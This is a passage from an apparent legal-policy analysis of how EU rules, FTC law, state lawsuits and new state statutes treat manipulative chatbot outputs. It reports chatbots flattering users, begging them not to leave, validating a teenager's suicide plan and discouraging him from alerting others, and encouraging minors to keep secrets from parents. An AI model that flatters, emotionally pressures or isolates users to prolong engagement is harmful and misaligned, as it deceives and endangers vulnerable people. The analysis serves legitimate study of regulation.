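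The European Parliament and Council's regulation gives the AI Office powers that could help with the problem of proof. The office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works, require the company to keep relevant data, inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. An investigator could use these powers to obtain the records of what users did after each kind of goodbye. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case without finding a violation. Such a settlement might quickly stop the chatbot from begging, but it would not clarify what "purposefully manipulative" and "significant harm" mean.

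The same regulation left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged but added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission had concluded that the manipulation bans did not cover these systems, because the systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behavior. Even a gravely harmful practice therefore falls outside Article 5(1)(a) if it distorts nobody's decision.

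Under the new bans, by contrast, a company that does not intend its system to produce the forbidden images breaks the law only if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An auditor can test the safeguards by trying to produce the images many times and counting the successes. A ban on manipulative pleading could use the same structure, which would avoid the argument over what "purposefully" means. However, the preamble to the new bans lists the body parts that make an image intimate, and no one has yet written a comparable list of what makes a sentence manipulative.

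## US federal law on deceptive and unfair practices, applied to conversation

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5 of the AI Act. When a chatbot flatters or pressures an American user, the federal law most likely to apply is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces them, has since applied them to encyclopedia sales, diet products and checkout pages. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5, but state attorneys general bring cases under similar state laws.

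"Deceptive" and "unfair" are separate charges with separate tests, and the FTC has to prove only one of them.

The FTC (1983) set out the deception test in a letter to Congress. What a company says, does or leaves out is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the practice actually misled anyone. It looks at a company's whole course of dealing, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". If the company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react.

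Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). As PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45* summarizes it, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause serious harm to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and benefits do not outweigh it.

Neither test requires intent, so the FTC avoids the European argument over the word "purposefully". In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, treats it as well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception.

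### Epic Games and Amazon

*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 FTC staff report, groups dark patterns by whether they create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorized charges, or obscure privacy choices.

The case against Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, followed that December. Players could buy costumes and other items with a single button press, and the button layout was inconsistent. According to the FTC, people bought things by accident while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for a screen to load, or trying to preview an item. Epic had received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges, and its own employees had raised concerns. The FTC also alleged that the company had used internal tests to make its cancel and refund features harder to find, and had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their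 card companies. The agency called the unauthorized charges and the lockouts unfair, so it didn't need to identify a false statement. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The order forbids Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent, through dark patterns or otherwise, and from locking accounts over disputed charges.

The Amazon case concerned Prime, a paid membership that renews automatically. The FTC sued under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which governs online subscriptions. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that regulators objected that Amazon buried details of cost and renewal during enrollment and labeled an opt-out button "No, I don't want Free Shipping." *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Settlement with Amazon* (2025) describes the complaint as alleging that customers on phones couldn't read all the text beneath the "No thanks"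 link without scrolling or pressing an arrow. To cancel, members had to get through a process known inside Amazon as "Iliad", which the FTC counted as four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

Internal documents strengthened the case. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the documents frequently mentioned "accidental" signups, and employees had asked for a fix. Willkie also cites the FTC's estimate that about 35 million people were enrolled unknowingly. The FTC alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt revenue.

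Amazon settled on the fourth day of a jury trial in September 2025. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The order requires clear disclosures and express informed consent, and it forbids difficult, confusing or time-consuming prompts when members cancel. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* adds that Amazon must provide a clear button for declining Prime and remove the button about free shipping. Smith (2025), in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, reported that Amazon maintained it had always followed the law.

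Because both companies settled, neither case produced a verdict on what makes a design manipulative. The judge in the Amazon case ruled before trial that the company had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms, and he rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague. But ROSCA's duties to disclose the terms, get informed consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges are much more specific than a duty not to manipulate people.

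The facts also suited the FTC. Everyone who reached a given page saw much the same button, so one screenshot could show what an enormous number of people had seen. The injury was a charge on a card. Hardly anyone wants to subscribe by accident, so the FTC could easily explain how the outcome differed from what customers intended.

### Finding the practice in a conversation

Suppose the widower from the European example lives in Ohio, and his companion chatbot begs him to stay whenever he says good night. The chatbot words each plea differently and draws on what that user has told it, so no single screenshot can show what every user sees. The company could argue that a few alarming transcripts prove nothing about its product.

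The FTC could respond by charging the company over a practice rather than a single chatbot sentence. The practice would be rewarding the model for longer conversations and then offering it to the public even though it begged users to stay. The training criteria, the standing instructions given to the model and the company's comparisons between versions would show when and how it made those decisions, and would serve as evidence as screens and memos did in the Amazon case. Chat logs would show how often the chatbot begs and what users do next.

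The FTC can subpoena all of this, so the variety of conversations makes proof harder but not impossible. It would still have to draw a fair sample of conversations and persuade a judge that its staff had labeled the pleas correctly. It did not need to do either with a button.

### Which parts of the deception test get harder

The chatbot's claim that it will be frightened is presumably false, but it must also be material, and that depends on when the chatbot makes it. If the widower is trying to cancel his subscription, the plea clearly bears on a decision about the product. If he is only trying to go to bed, the company will say that he made no such decision. The FTC could reply that its definition of materiality includes a consumer's conduct regarding a product, and that staying on a companion app for another hour is such conduct. This seems a reasonable reading of the 1983 letter, although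 the FTC wrote it with purchases in mind.

The "reasonable consumer" element is probably no harder to prove for chatbots, and it may help the FTC. If a company markets companionship to lonely people, the FTC can judge its chatbot by how an ordinary lonely person would react, whereas Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out loneliness. Telling users they are talking to an AI might not protect the company either, because the FTC warned in 1983 that pro forma disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message.

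Flattery, such as a chatbot calling a writer's ordinary short story a masterpiece, is harder to fit into the test because the FTC generally doesn't pursue opinions or puffery, meaning exaggerations so obvious that ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. An opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, but that exception is of little use when no one can show what a chatbot believes. An opinion can also be deceptive if the listener reasonably takes it as an implied statement of fact. This exception is more promising, because a writer who asks whether his story is ready for literary agents may well take the answer as an informed prediction about the market. The FTC has rejected puffery defenses before, including one for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle".

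Materiality would remain a problem, since the praise mainly affects what the writer does with his story. The FTC would have to connect the praise to his use of the chatbot, perhaps by showing that people who receive more of it are more likely to keep paying.

The writer may also have wanted the praise. If he asked for encouragement, the chatbot didn't mislead him by giving it. If he asked for a blunt assessment and got flattery, the chatbot failed to follow his instruction. Sayyed would limit deception cases about outputs to things that can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. Two auditors would find that easier to judge than whether praise was excessive, though they would still need some idea of what a blunt assessment of the story would look like. Most users never give such an instruction, so the limit would exclude most flattery.

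The FTC's easiest cases are those in which a company has made a promise about flattery itself. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) mentions Truthly, a Catholic chatbot whose slogan contrasts it with rivals "built to agree with you" and promises the truth instead. If such a chatbot regularly agreed with users who were wrong, the FTC could compare the slogan with the outputs, much as it does with any other advertisement. It could try the same with the section against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI would answer that the document describes an aim and that few customers have read it. Such a case could also discourage companies from publishing rules like these.

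### Which parts of the unfairness test get harder

An unfairness charge requires substantial injury but not a false statement. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, that injury is usually a loss of money or a risk to health or safety, and emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The statement allows for a possible exception in an extreme case where tangible injury is also clear, citing the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. The widower's chatbot also keeps him up at night, but he opened the app himself and may have enjoyed the conversation.

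At least one federal appeals court has counted lost time toward injury. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned a website that let fraudsters create checks on other people's bank accounts, and the court took account of the time and trouble that victims spent getting their money back. Those victims lost time because of theft, however, and the widower has lost only time.

Under the 1980 statement, a small harm to a large number of people can also count as substantial injury. The FTC could therefore add up an hour of lost sleep across a million users, if it first showed that most of them were worse off for losing it. Its case would be much simpler against a chatbot that tells a man to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, because that advice puts his health at risk.

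The FTC must also show that users could not reasonably avoid the injury. Fortnite players couldn't avoid purchases they didn't know they were making, but the widower can read the plea and close the app. The 1980 statement still helps, because its test is whether a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making. One of its examples is undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients. Using the widower's grief to keep him talking is at least comparable. The flattered writer could ask someone else to read his story, but he has little reason to if he believes the chatbot.

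Companionship greatly benefits some lonely people, and the company would count every contented user in its favor. The FTC could narrow the comparison by asking what benefit the begging adds to an otherwise identical chatbot. If the company had tested a version that simply said good night, its own results might show this.

The comparison is less favorable to the FTC in cases of flattery, because many users prefer the flattering version. The company would treat that preference as proof of a benefit, while the FTC would say that people might choose differently if they knew the praise was inflated. Each could be right about some users. An experiment could test this by telling people how the two versions differ and then letting them choose. Without such evidence, the FTC would be asking a court to overrule what customers apparently want.

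Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general laws against fraud and harm are ready for new technology, and that statutes written for a particular technology tend to be brittle. That seems largely right for broken promises and obstructed cancellations. But Section 5 offers much less protection against praise that gradually changes how someone sees his own work or his family, because its tests grew out of disputes about what people buy.

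### The 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering

The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on July 1, 2026, sets out how the agency would apply deception law to chatbot outputs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, the agency says companies are likely to deceive users if they "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" and away from those users set or reasonably expect. A company could avoid liability with a sufficiently prominent disclosure.

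The proposal is mainly about politics. It carries out an executive order on state AI laws, and the FTC (2026) announced it as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives". But the reasoning would apply equally to training chatbots to increase engagement. A company that tells people its companion is there to support them, while training it to prolong conversations, is also pursuing an objective that those people didn't set. This might be easier to prove than political bias, since the FTC could compare the advertising with the training criteria and wouldn't have to decide what a neutral answer looks like. Sayyed insists that if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the principle has to apply whatever the purpose.

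Sayyed also thinks the FTC has assumed too much about what users expect. The draft infers a general promise of faithful outputs partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he regards as puffery. It also cites a finding that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they expect about how companies train them. In a flattery case, if a survey found that most users already assume companion apps try to keep them talking, the theory would be hard to apply to those apps, however harmful the practice was. Techdirt objects more bluntly that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer.

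*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argues that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a model's behavior as a whole, although individual facts in an output can be right or wrong. Training on human preferences always involves choices about what a good answer is. Sayyed notes that a request for advice about a marriage has many defensible answers.

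The FTC would generally excuse hallucinations that result from technical limits. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency is concerned with intentional steering through design. As in the EU, unintended sycophancy fits neither category well, but a company would have a much weaker excuse if it kept training on a signal such as thumbs-up ratings after learning that the signal caused sycophancy.

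Critics also object to the proposal on free-speech grounds and dispute the FTC's view that it can override some state laws. The public comment period closed on July 31. The FTC appears not to have issued a final statement by early December, and such a statement would not bind the courts.

### Inquiries, and the missing definition

FTC staff had addressed manipulative chatbots more directly in May 2023, when agency attorney Michael Atleson warned in a blog post, *The Luring Test*, that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their intended goals. He was particularly concerned about decisions on money, health, education, housing and jobs. The idea of intended goals is useful because a user who says good night has stated a goal, which is to end the conversation. But a staff blog post creates no legal duties, and the FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case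 that turned Atleson's warning into a legal test.

In January 2025, advocacy groups including the Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the FTC to investigate the companion app Replika. They accused the company of misleading advertising and of designing its chatbot to make users emotionally dependent, for example by sending intimate messages early in the relationship. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a 67-page FTC complaint among the legal pressures on companion apps. The FTC does not have to respond to such complaints, and it does not appear to have issued an order against Replika's maker in response.

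In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how they produce outputs and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release. The orders rest on the FTC's power to conduct studies, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The answers could supply much of the evidence that a case like the widower's would need, but the agency doesn't appear to have published its findings.

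The FTC began a more confrontational inquiry in the summer of 2026. By mid-October it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The marketing materials could matter for a deception case, but none of the reported demands specifically concerns flattery or emotional pressure. No charges appear to have followed so far.

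The FTC's completed AI cases are more conventional. It acted against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" and against Workado for exaggerating how accurately its software detected AI-written text. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Each company misdescribed a product to its buyers. No public FTC order or settlement appears to define a manipulative or flattering output.

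A successful case would also cost a company less than one might expect from the Amazon settlement. For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC can usually get an order to stop but no civil penalty. It can seek penalties if the company violates a final order or knowingly violates a specific rule. Amazon's $1 billion penalty depended on ROSCA, which has the force of such a rule. A chatbot could violate ROSCA by obstructing a subscriber's attempt to cancel, but not merely by overpraising his short stories.

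The first federal definition may therefore come from a settlement. According to Curi, Anthropic has already warned investors that the current investigation could change how it designs its models. A settlement with the maker of the widower's app might forbid the chatbot to express distress when a user says he is leaving, a rule that two auditors could check in the logs with little disagreement. But the settlement would bind only that company. Its competitors' chatbots could keep expressing distress until the FTC brought a case against each company or Congress passed a law.

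## Lawsuits by states and families over flattering chatbot design

State attorneys general and bereaved families are suing chatbot companies under state consumer protection and product liability laws, without waiting for the FTC or Congress to define a manipulative output. Those laws don't mention sycophancy, so each plaintiff has to present flattery as part of a wrong that courts already recognize, such as a false claim about safety or a defective design.

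### The attorneys general's letter of December 2025

In a letter dated December 9, 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and territories told 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, that sycophantic outputs might already violate state law (Attorneys General, 2025). Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday led the coalition, according to *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025).

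A footnote in the attorneys general's letter defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to pursue human approval "single-mindedly". The model may do this by exploiting quirks in its human raters, especially through overly flattering or agreeable responses. The footnote also lists validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". Elsewhere, the attorneys general cite OpenAI's May 2025 post about GPT-4o for nearly the same list.

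An auditor would have trouble applying this definition. Transcripts don't show what a model is pursuing, and the letter gives no baseline for deciding when an output is "overly" flattering. Validating a doubt is sometimes right, such as when a woman doubts that a caller is really from her bank. The words "not intended" fit the GPT-4o update, but read literally, they would excuse a company that meant to make its users angry.

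The attorneys general also call sycophantic outputs dark patterns, a concept that regulators already use against websites. They cite DarkBench, a research benchmark, but no statute or judgment. A company could object that a dark pattern is a design choice and that it never chose any particular sentence its chatbot produced. The letter contains a partial reply, which is that developers choose how much weight to give thumbs-up ratings in training.

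In the letter, the attorneys general cite four existing duties: to warn users of risks, to keep defective products off the market, to avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They ask the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by January 16, 2026, including a permanent on-screen warning, independent audits that regulators can review, a recall procedure, and named executives who are accountable for sycophancy. They also want companies to separate decisions about model safety from revenue optimization.

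Two auditors could easily agree on whether a chatbot displays a warning or whether a company has assigned the job to an executive. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a company has run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before release, because the letter specifies no prompts, scoring method or acceptable failure rate. Another safeguard would have companies notify users who received potentially harmful sycophantic outputs, but this requires a reliable way to label individual messages, which the definition does not provide.

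The letter is not binding, but the attorneys general of Florida, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia signed it and have since sued OpenAI.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), dated June 1, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It describes sycophancy as a design feature that makes ChatGPT reluctant to tell users no, so that they keep talking. ChatGPT allegedly adds to the effect by remembering what users have revealed, referring to itself as "I", imitating emotion and suggesting ways to continue the conversation. Florida says longer conversations give OpenAI more training data and lead more people to buy subscriptions.

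Florida's most detailed example of flattery is the case of Allan Brooks, who never finished high school. ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a historic mathematical discovery and repeatedly assured him that it was real. According to the complaint, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs and found agreement in 86% of the exchanges and flattery in 91%. The complaint doesn't explain how Adler decided that a message was flattering. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, because "yes" may have been the right answer in many of those conversations.

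Brooks's case also helps the state because ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. This links flattery to a purchase, the kind of decision consumer law protects most clearly. However, Brooks lives in Ontario, so Florida would need to find similar cases among its own residents.

Sycophancy is prominent in Florida's factual allegations, but none of the ten counts names it. The table shows the legal theories most relevant to chatbot design.

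| Legal theory | What Florida alleges | What Florida must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and adequately tested, and ChatGPT presents itself as having human characteristics | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| Unfair practice | ChatGPT has features that promote compulsive use, and OpenAI neither tested it adequately nor checked users' ages | Conduct that offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious |
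| Unconscionable practice | OpenAI offers take-it-or-leave-it terms and misleads people about safety | No meaningful choice for consumers, and terms that unreasonably favor OpenAI |
| Design defect | ChatGPT volunteers suggestions about self-harm and violence, and causes addiction in teenagers | A product less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or with risks that outweigh its benefits, and resulting injury |
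| Failure to warn | OpenAI never warned users of these dangers | A danger that OpenAI knew or should have known about, no adequate warning, and resulting injury |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | A material false statement that OpenAI knew or should have known was false, and on which consumers relied |

Florida's strongest claim seems to be that OpenAI falsely advertised its chatbot as safe. The state can compare the advertisements with what OpenAI knew, and it can use sycophantic transcripts as evidence without proving that sycophancy is unlawful. OpenAI can argue that nobody takes "safe" to mean perfectly safe.

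The claim about human characteristics is easier to check but too broad. An auditor can count first-person pronouns, but almost every chatbot uses them, and a reasonable consumer may not be misled by the word "I". Unconscionability seems to fit flattery worst, because Florida defines it through contract terms, which don't include compliments.

The unfairness count comes closest to addressing the flattering design itself, because it refers to compulsive use. On that count, Florida would have much the same difficulty as the FTC would in showing that the harm outweighs what users gain from a warm and encouraging chatbot. The negligence counts rest on OpenAI's conduct. Florida alleges that the company moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of Google and replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation. A judge could find that careless without deciding what counts as excessive praise.

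Florida is seeking damages, a permanent injunction and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI set out to flatter anyone. The complaint doesn't specify whether each advertisement, user or message counts as a violation, so the total could vary enormously.

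In September 2026 the state also asked for a temporary injunction. The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

Eight more states sued in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. This theory is more useful than one that treats praise as harmful in itself, because it explains why a user might act on later bad advice. It also requires more evidence, since a state would have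 to show that ChatGPT's earlier agreeableness contributed to the user's later reliance on it.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the suits rely on state consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. An auditor could check transcripts for such discouragement much more easily than for sycophancy in general. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) says the states want tougher safeguards.

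The alleged incidents may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That wouldn't excuse past violations, but it could weaken the case for an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

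### The family suits and the theory of a defective product

Families have relied mainly on product liability. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer can owe damages for an injury that its defective product caused. The family must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but it doesn't have to prove false advertising or an intent to manipulate. A company is generally responsible only for dangers it could have foreseen.

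In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide after a final exchange with it. Garcia's case concerned attachment more than inflated praise. She argued that the company had made its characters seem human, encouraged emotional dependence and offered the app to children without adequate protections.

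On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly part of the app's design, but a chatbot's declaration of love looks more like expression.

Sycophancy is hard to classify as either a product defect or expression. A family can argue that it is a defect because training builds the tendency into the model. The company can answer that users encounter it only as words, and that courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The argument for a defect would be stronger if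 the family could show which training signal produced the flattery and how an earlier version of the model behaved. A collection of disturbing quotations would make it easier for the company to argue that the case is about expression.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and the agreement did not resolve whether a design that encourages emotional attachment is defective.

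Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Legislators later named Adam's Law after him. The Raines' case centers on validation. According to passages that Florida quotes from their complaint, ChatGPT told Adam it wouldn't try to talk him out of his feelings and praised his plan as "darkly poetic". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

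The Raines have a fairly strong argument on foreseeability. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, so the company had the information to recognize the danger during the conversations. They can also point to a feasible alternative design, such as one that ends these conversations and directs the user to help. California law also helps them, because once a plaintiff proves that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

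Causation is probably the most difficult element. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam practical information as well as validation, and a jury may be unable to separate their effects from each other or from his existing distress. If the information alone was enough to cause his death, the case has little bearing on flattery. The Raines can respond that the validation kept him talking to ChatGPT and away from his family, and the exchange about the sign is their best evidence for that.

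Florida applies OpenAI's admission about sycophancy to the model that Adam and several others used, but OpenAI was describing the update of late April 2025, and Adam died on April 11. His parents would therefore need separate evidence that the earlier version was already too validating.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that their case is one of several family suits against OpenAI now before a San Francisco court. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether sycophancy is a design defect.

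### OpenAI's defenses, and what a specific statute would change

OpenAI responded to the Raines in November 2025 by blaming Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms, which require parental permission for users under 18 and forbid circumventing safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both that claim and the family's quotations could be accurate. An auditor who counted only referrals to help might pass the chatbot even though it would fail a check for validation of suicidal plans.

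OpenAI has made broader arguments in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its claim that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* adds that OpenAI denies it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn. This foreseeability defense should be weaker when the victim is the user, because a person who confides suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT has revealed the danger to it. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defense in the shooting lawsuits.

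OpenAI responds to the states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, and says that no system can be perfect. It is also trying to keep Florida's case from going before a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

A specific statute would remove some of these disputes. Suppose a law forbade chatbots to discourage a child from confiding in a parent. A state could prove a violation with the transcript and the child's age. It would not have to find a misleading advertisement, weigh ChatGPT's benefits against its harms or argue about what counts as a product. A family seeking damages for a death would still have to prove causation, because a statute that makes conduct unlawful usually doesn't establish that the conduct caused the death.

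The existing laws cover harmful designs that no legislature has thought to list, so a state can use them against a new form of emotional pressure as soon as it appears. The drawback is that OpenAI can't predict which outputs will cause it to lose the case.

### What a judgment or settlement could define

A jury verdict for the Raines might do very little to clarify what makes a chatbot defective. Jurors could find ChatGPT defective because it validated Adam's plans, gave him practical information or failed to end the conversation, and a general verdict wouldn't specify which. The judge could ask jurors separate questions about each feature, and other companies would learn much more from the answers.

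Florida's rules of civil procedure require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without simply referring to another document. The state's complaint asks the court to stop the "acts and practices set forth above", but an injunction with that wording wouldn't be detailed enough. An order against sycophancy would have to specify what ChatGPT must stop doing. Since none of the counts names sycophancy, the state could also win without anyone trying to specify this.

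A settlement is a more likely source of a definition, and the states' case against Meta over addictive design shows how such a settlement might come about. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge rejected most of Meta's attempt to end the case before trial. In August 2026, Meta ended the trial by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and new child-safety measures.

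OpenAI and the states could negotiate similar terms for ChatGPT. The company might agree never to let ChatGPT urge a teenager to keep secrets from a parent. For sycophancy in general, it might agree to run a fixed set of test conversations before each release and to hold back any model that validates dangerous plans more often than a stated rate. The two sides can agree on a rate even if neither could prove in court that it is the right one.

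The lawsuits could also influence companies that are not being sued. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects Florida's lawsuit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators which chatbot behaviors they might ban. OpenAI says it wants rules that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company", but a verdict or settlement cannot create such rules.

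## Statutes that list forbidden chatbot behaviors

Legislatures can write rules for the whole industry. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington, New York and California passed bills that mention praise or flattery and list things a chatbot must not do with a minor. An attorney general relying on one of these lists has to show that the chatbot's outputs fit the list's wording, but doesn't have to find a false advertisement or a defective product.

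Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and New York's *S. 9051-B* (2026) both have an effective date of January 1, 2027. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The table compares their wording, except for the entries on self-harm, sexual content and advertising.

| Conduct | Washington HB 2225 | New York S. 9051-B | California SB 1119 |
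|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" | "Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| Claimed feelings | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave | Any suggestion that the chatbot "experiences human emotions", and any "emotional appeals" | Claims that the chatbot is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" |
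| Opinions | Not listed | The chatbot's "personal opinions", prompted or unprompted | Not listed |
| Questions about feelings | Not listed | Unprompted ones that go beyond a direct response | Not listed |
| Relationships | Imitating a romantic partner | Stating or implying a personal, professional or authority-figure role | Romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship |
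| Prolonging use | Discouraging breaks, or prompting the user to return for companionship | Pursuing engagement at the expense of safety guardrails | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| Reliance and secrecy | Promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot, or encouraging minors to withhold information from parents | Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help | Encouraging reliance for emotional support, or encouraging a child to conceal usage |
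| Spending | Requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going | Not listed | Requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going |

### What the three lists require an auditor to decide

Washington's bill lists eight examples of "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill doesn't define "manipulative" separately, so an auditor can ignore philosophers' disagreements about the word and check whether an output matches an example. An operator might argue that the provision's opening words still require an effect on the relationship, so a listed output is lawful if it neither starts nor prolongs an emotional one. The operator of a homework helper that overpraises every worksheet could plausibly use this defense.

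Three of the eight examples, those on excessive praise, isolation and discouraging breaks, contain the words "designed to". That wording would lead to much the same argument as "purposefully" in the EU's AI Act. Nobody at the company designed the sentence that a child read, though someone may have designed the training that made it likely.

The example about simulated distress avoids this argument. It applies when a user indicates that they want to end the conversation, cut down on use or delete the account, and the chatbot responds with pretended distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. An auditor can search the logs for users saying good night and read the next reply, and two auditors should nearly always agree on what they find.

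New York's list is longer and much broader. Its entry on flattery has no qualifier such as "excessive", but an auditor still needs a baseline, because praise only becomes flattery when it is insincere or out of proportion. The bill defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy", though it does define "deceptive as to minors", including the effect on "credulous and unthinking minors". The attorney general may issue regulations to carry out the act and could use them to define both terms.

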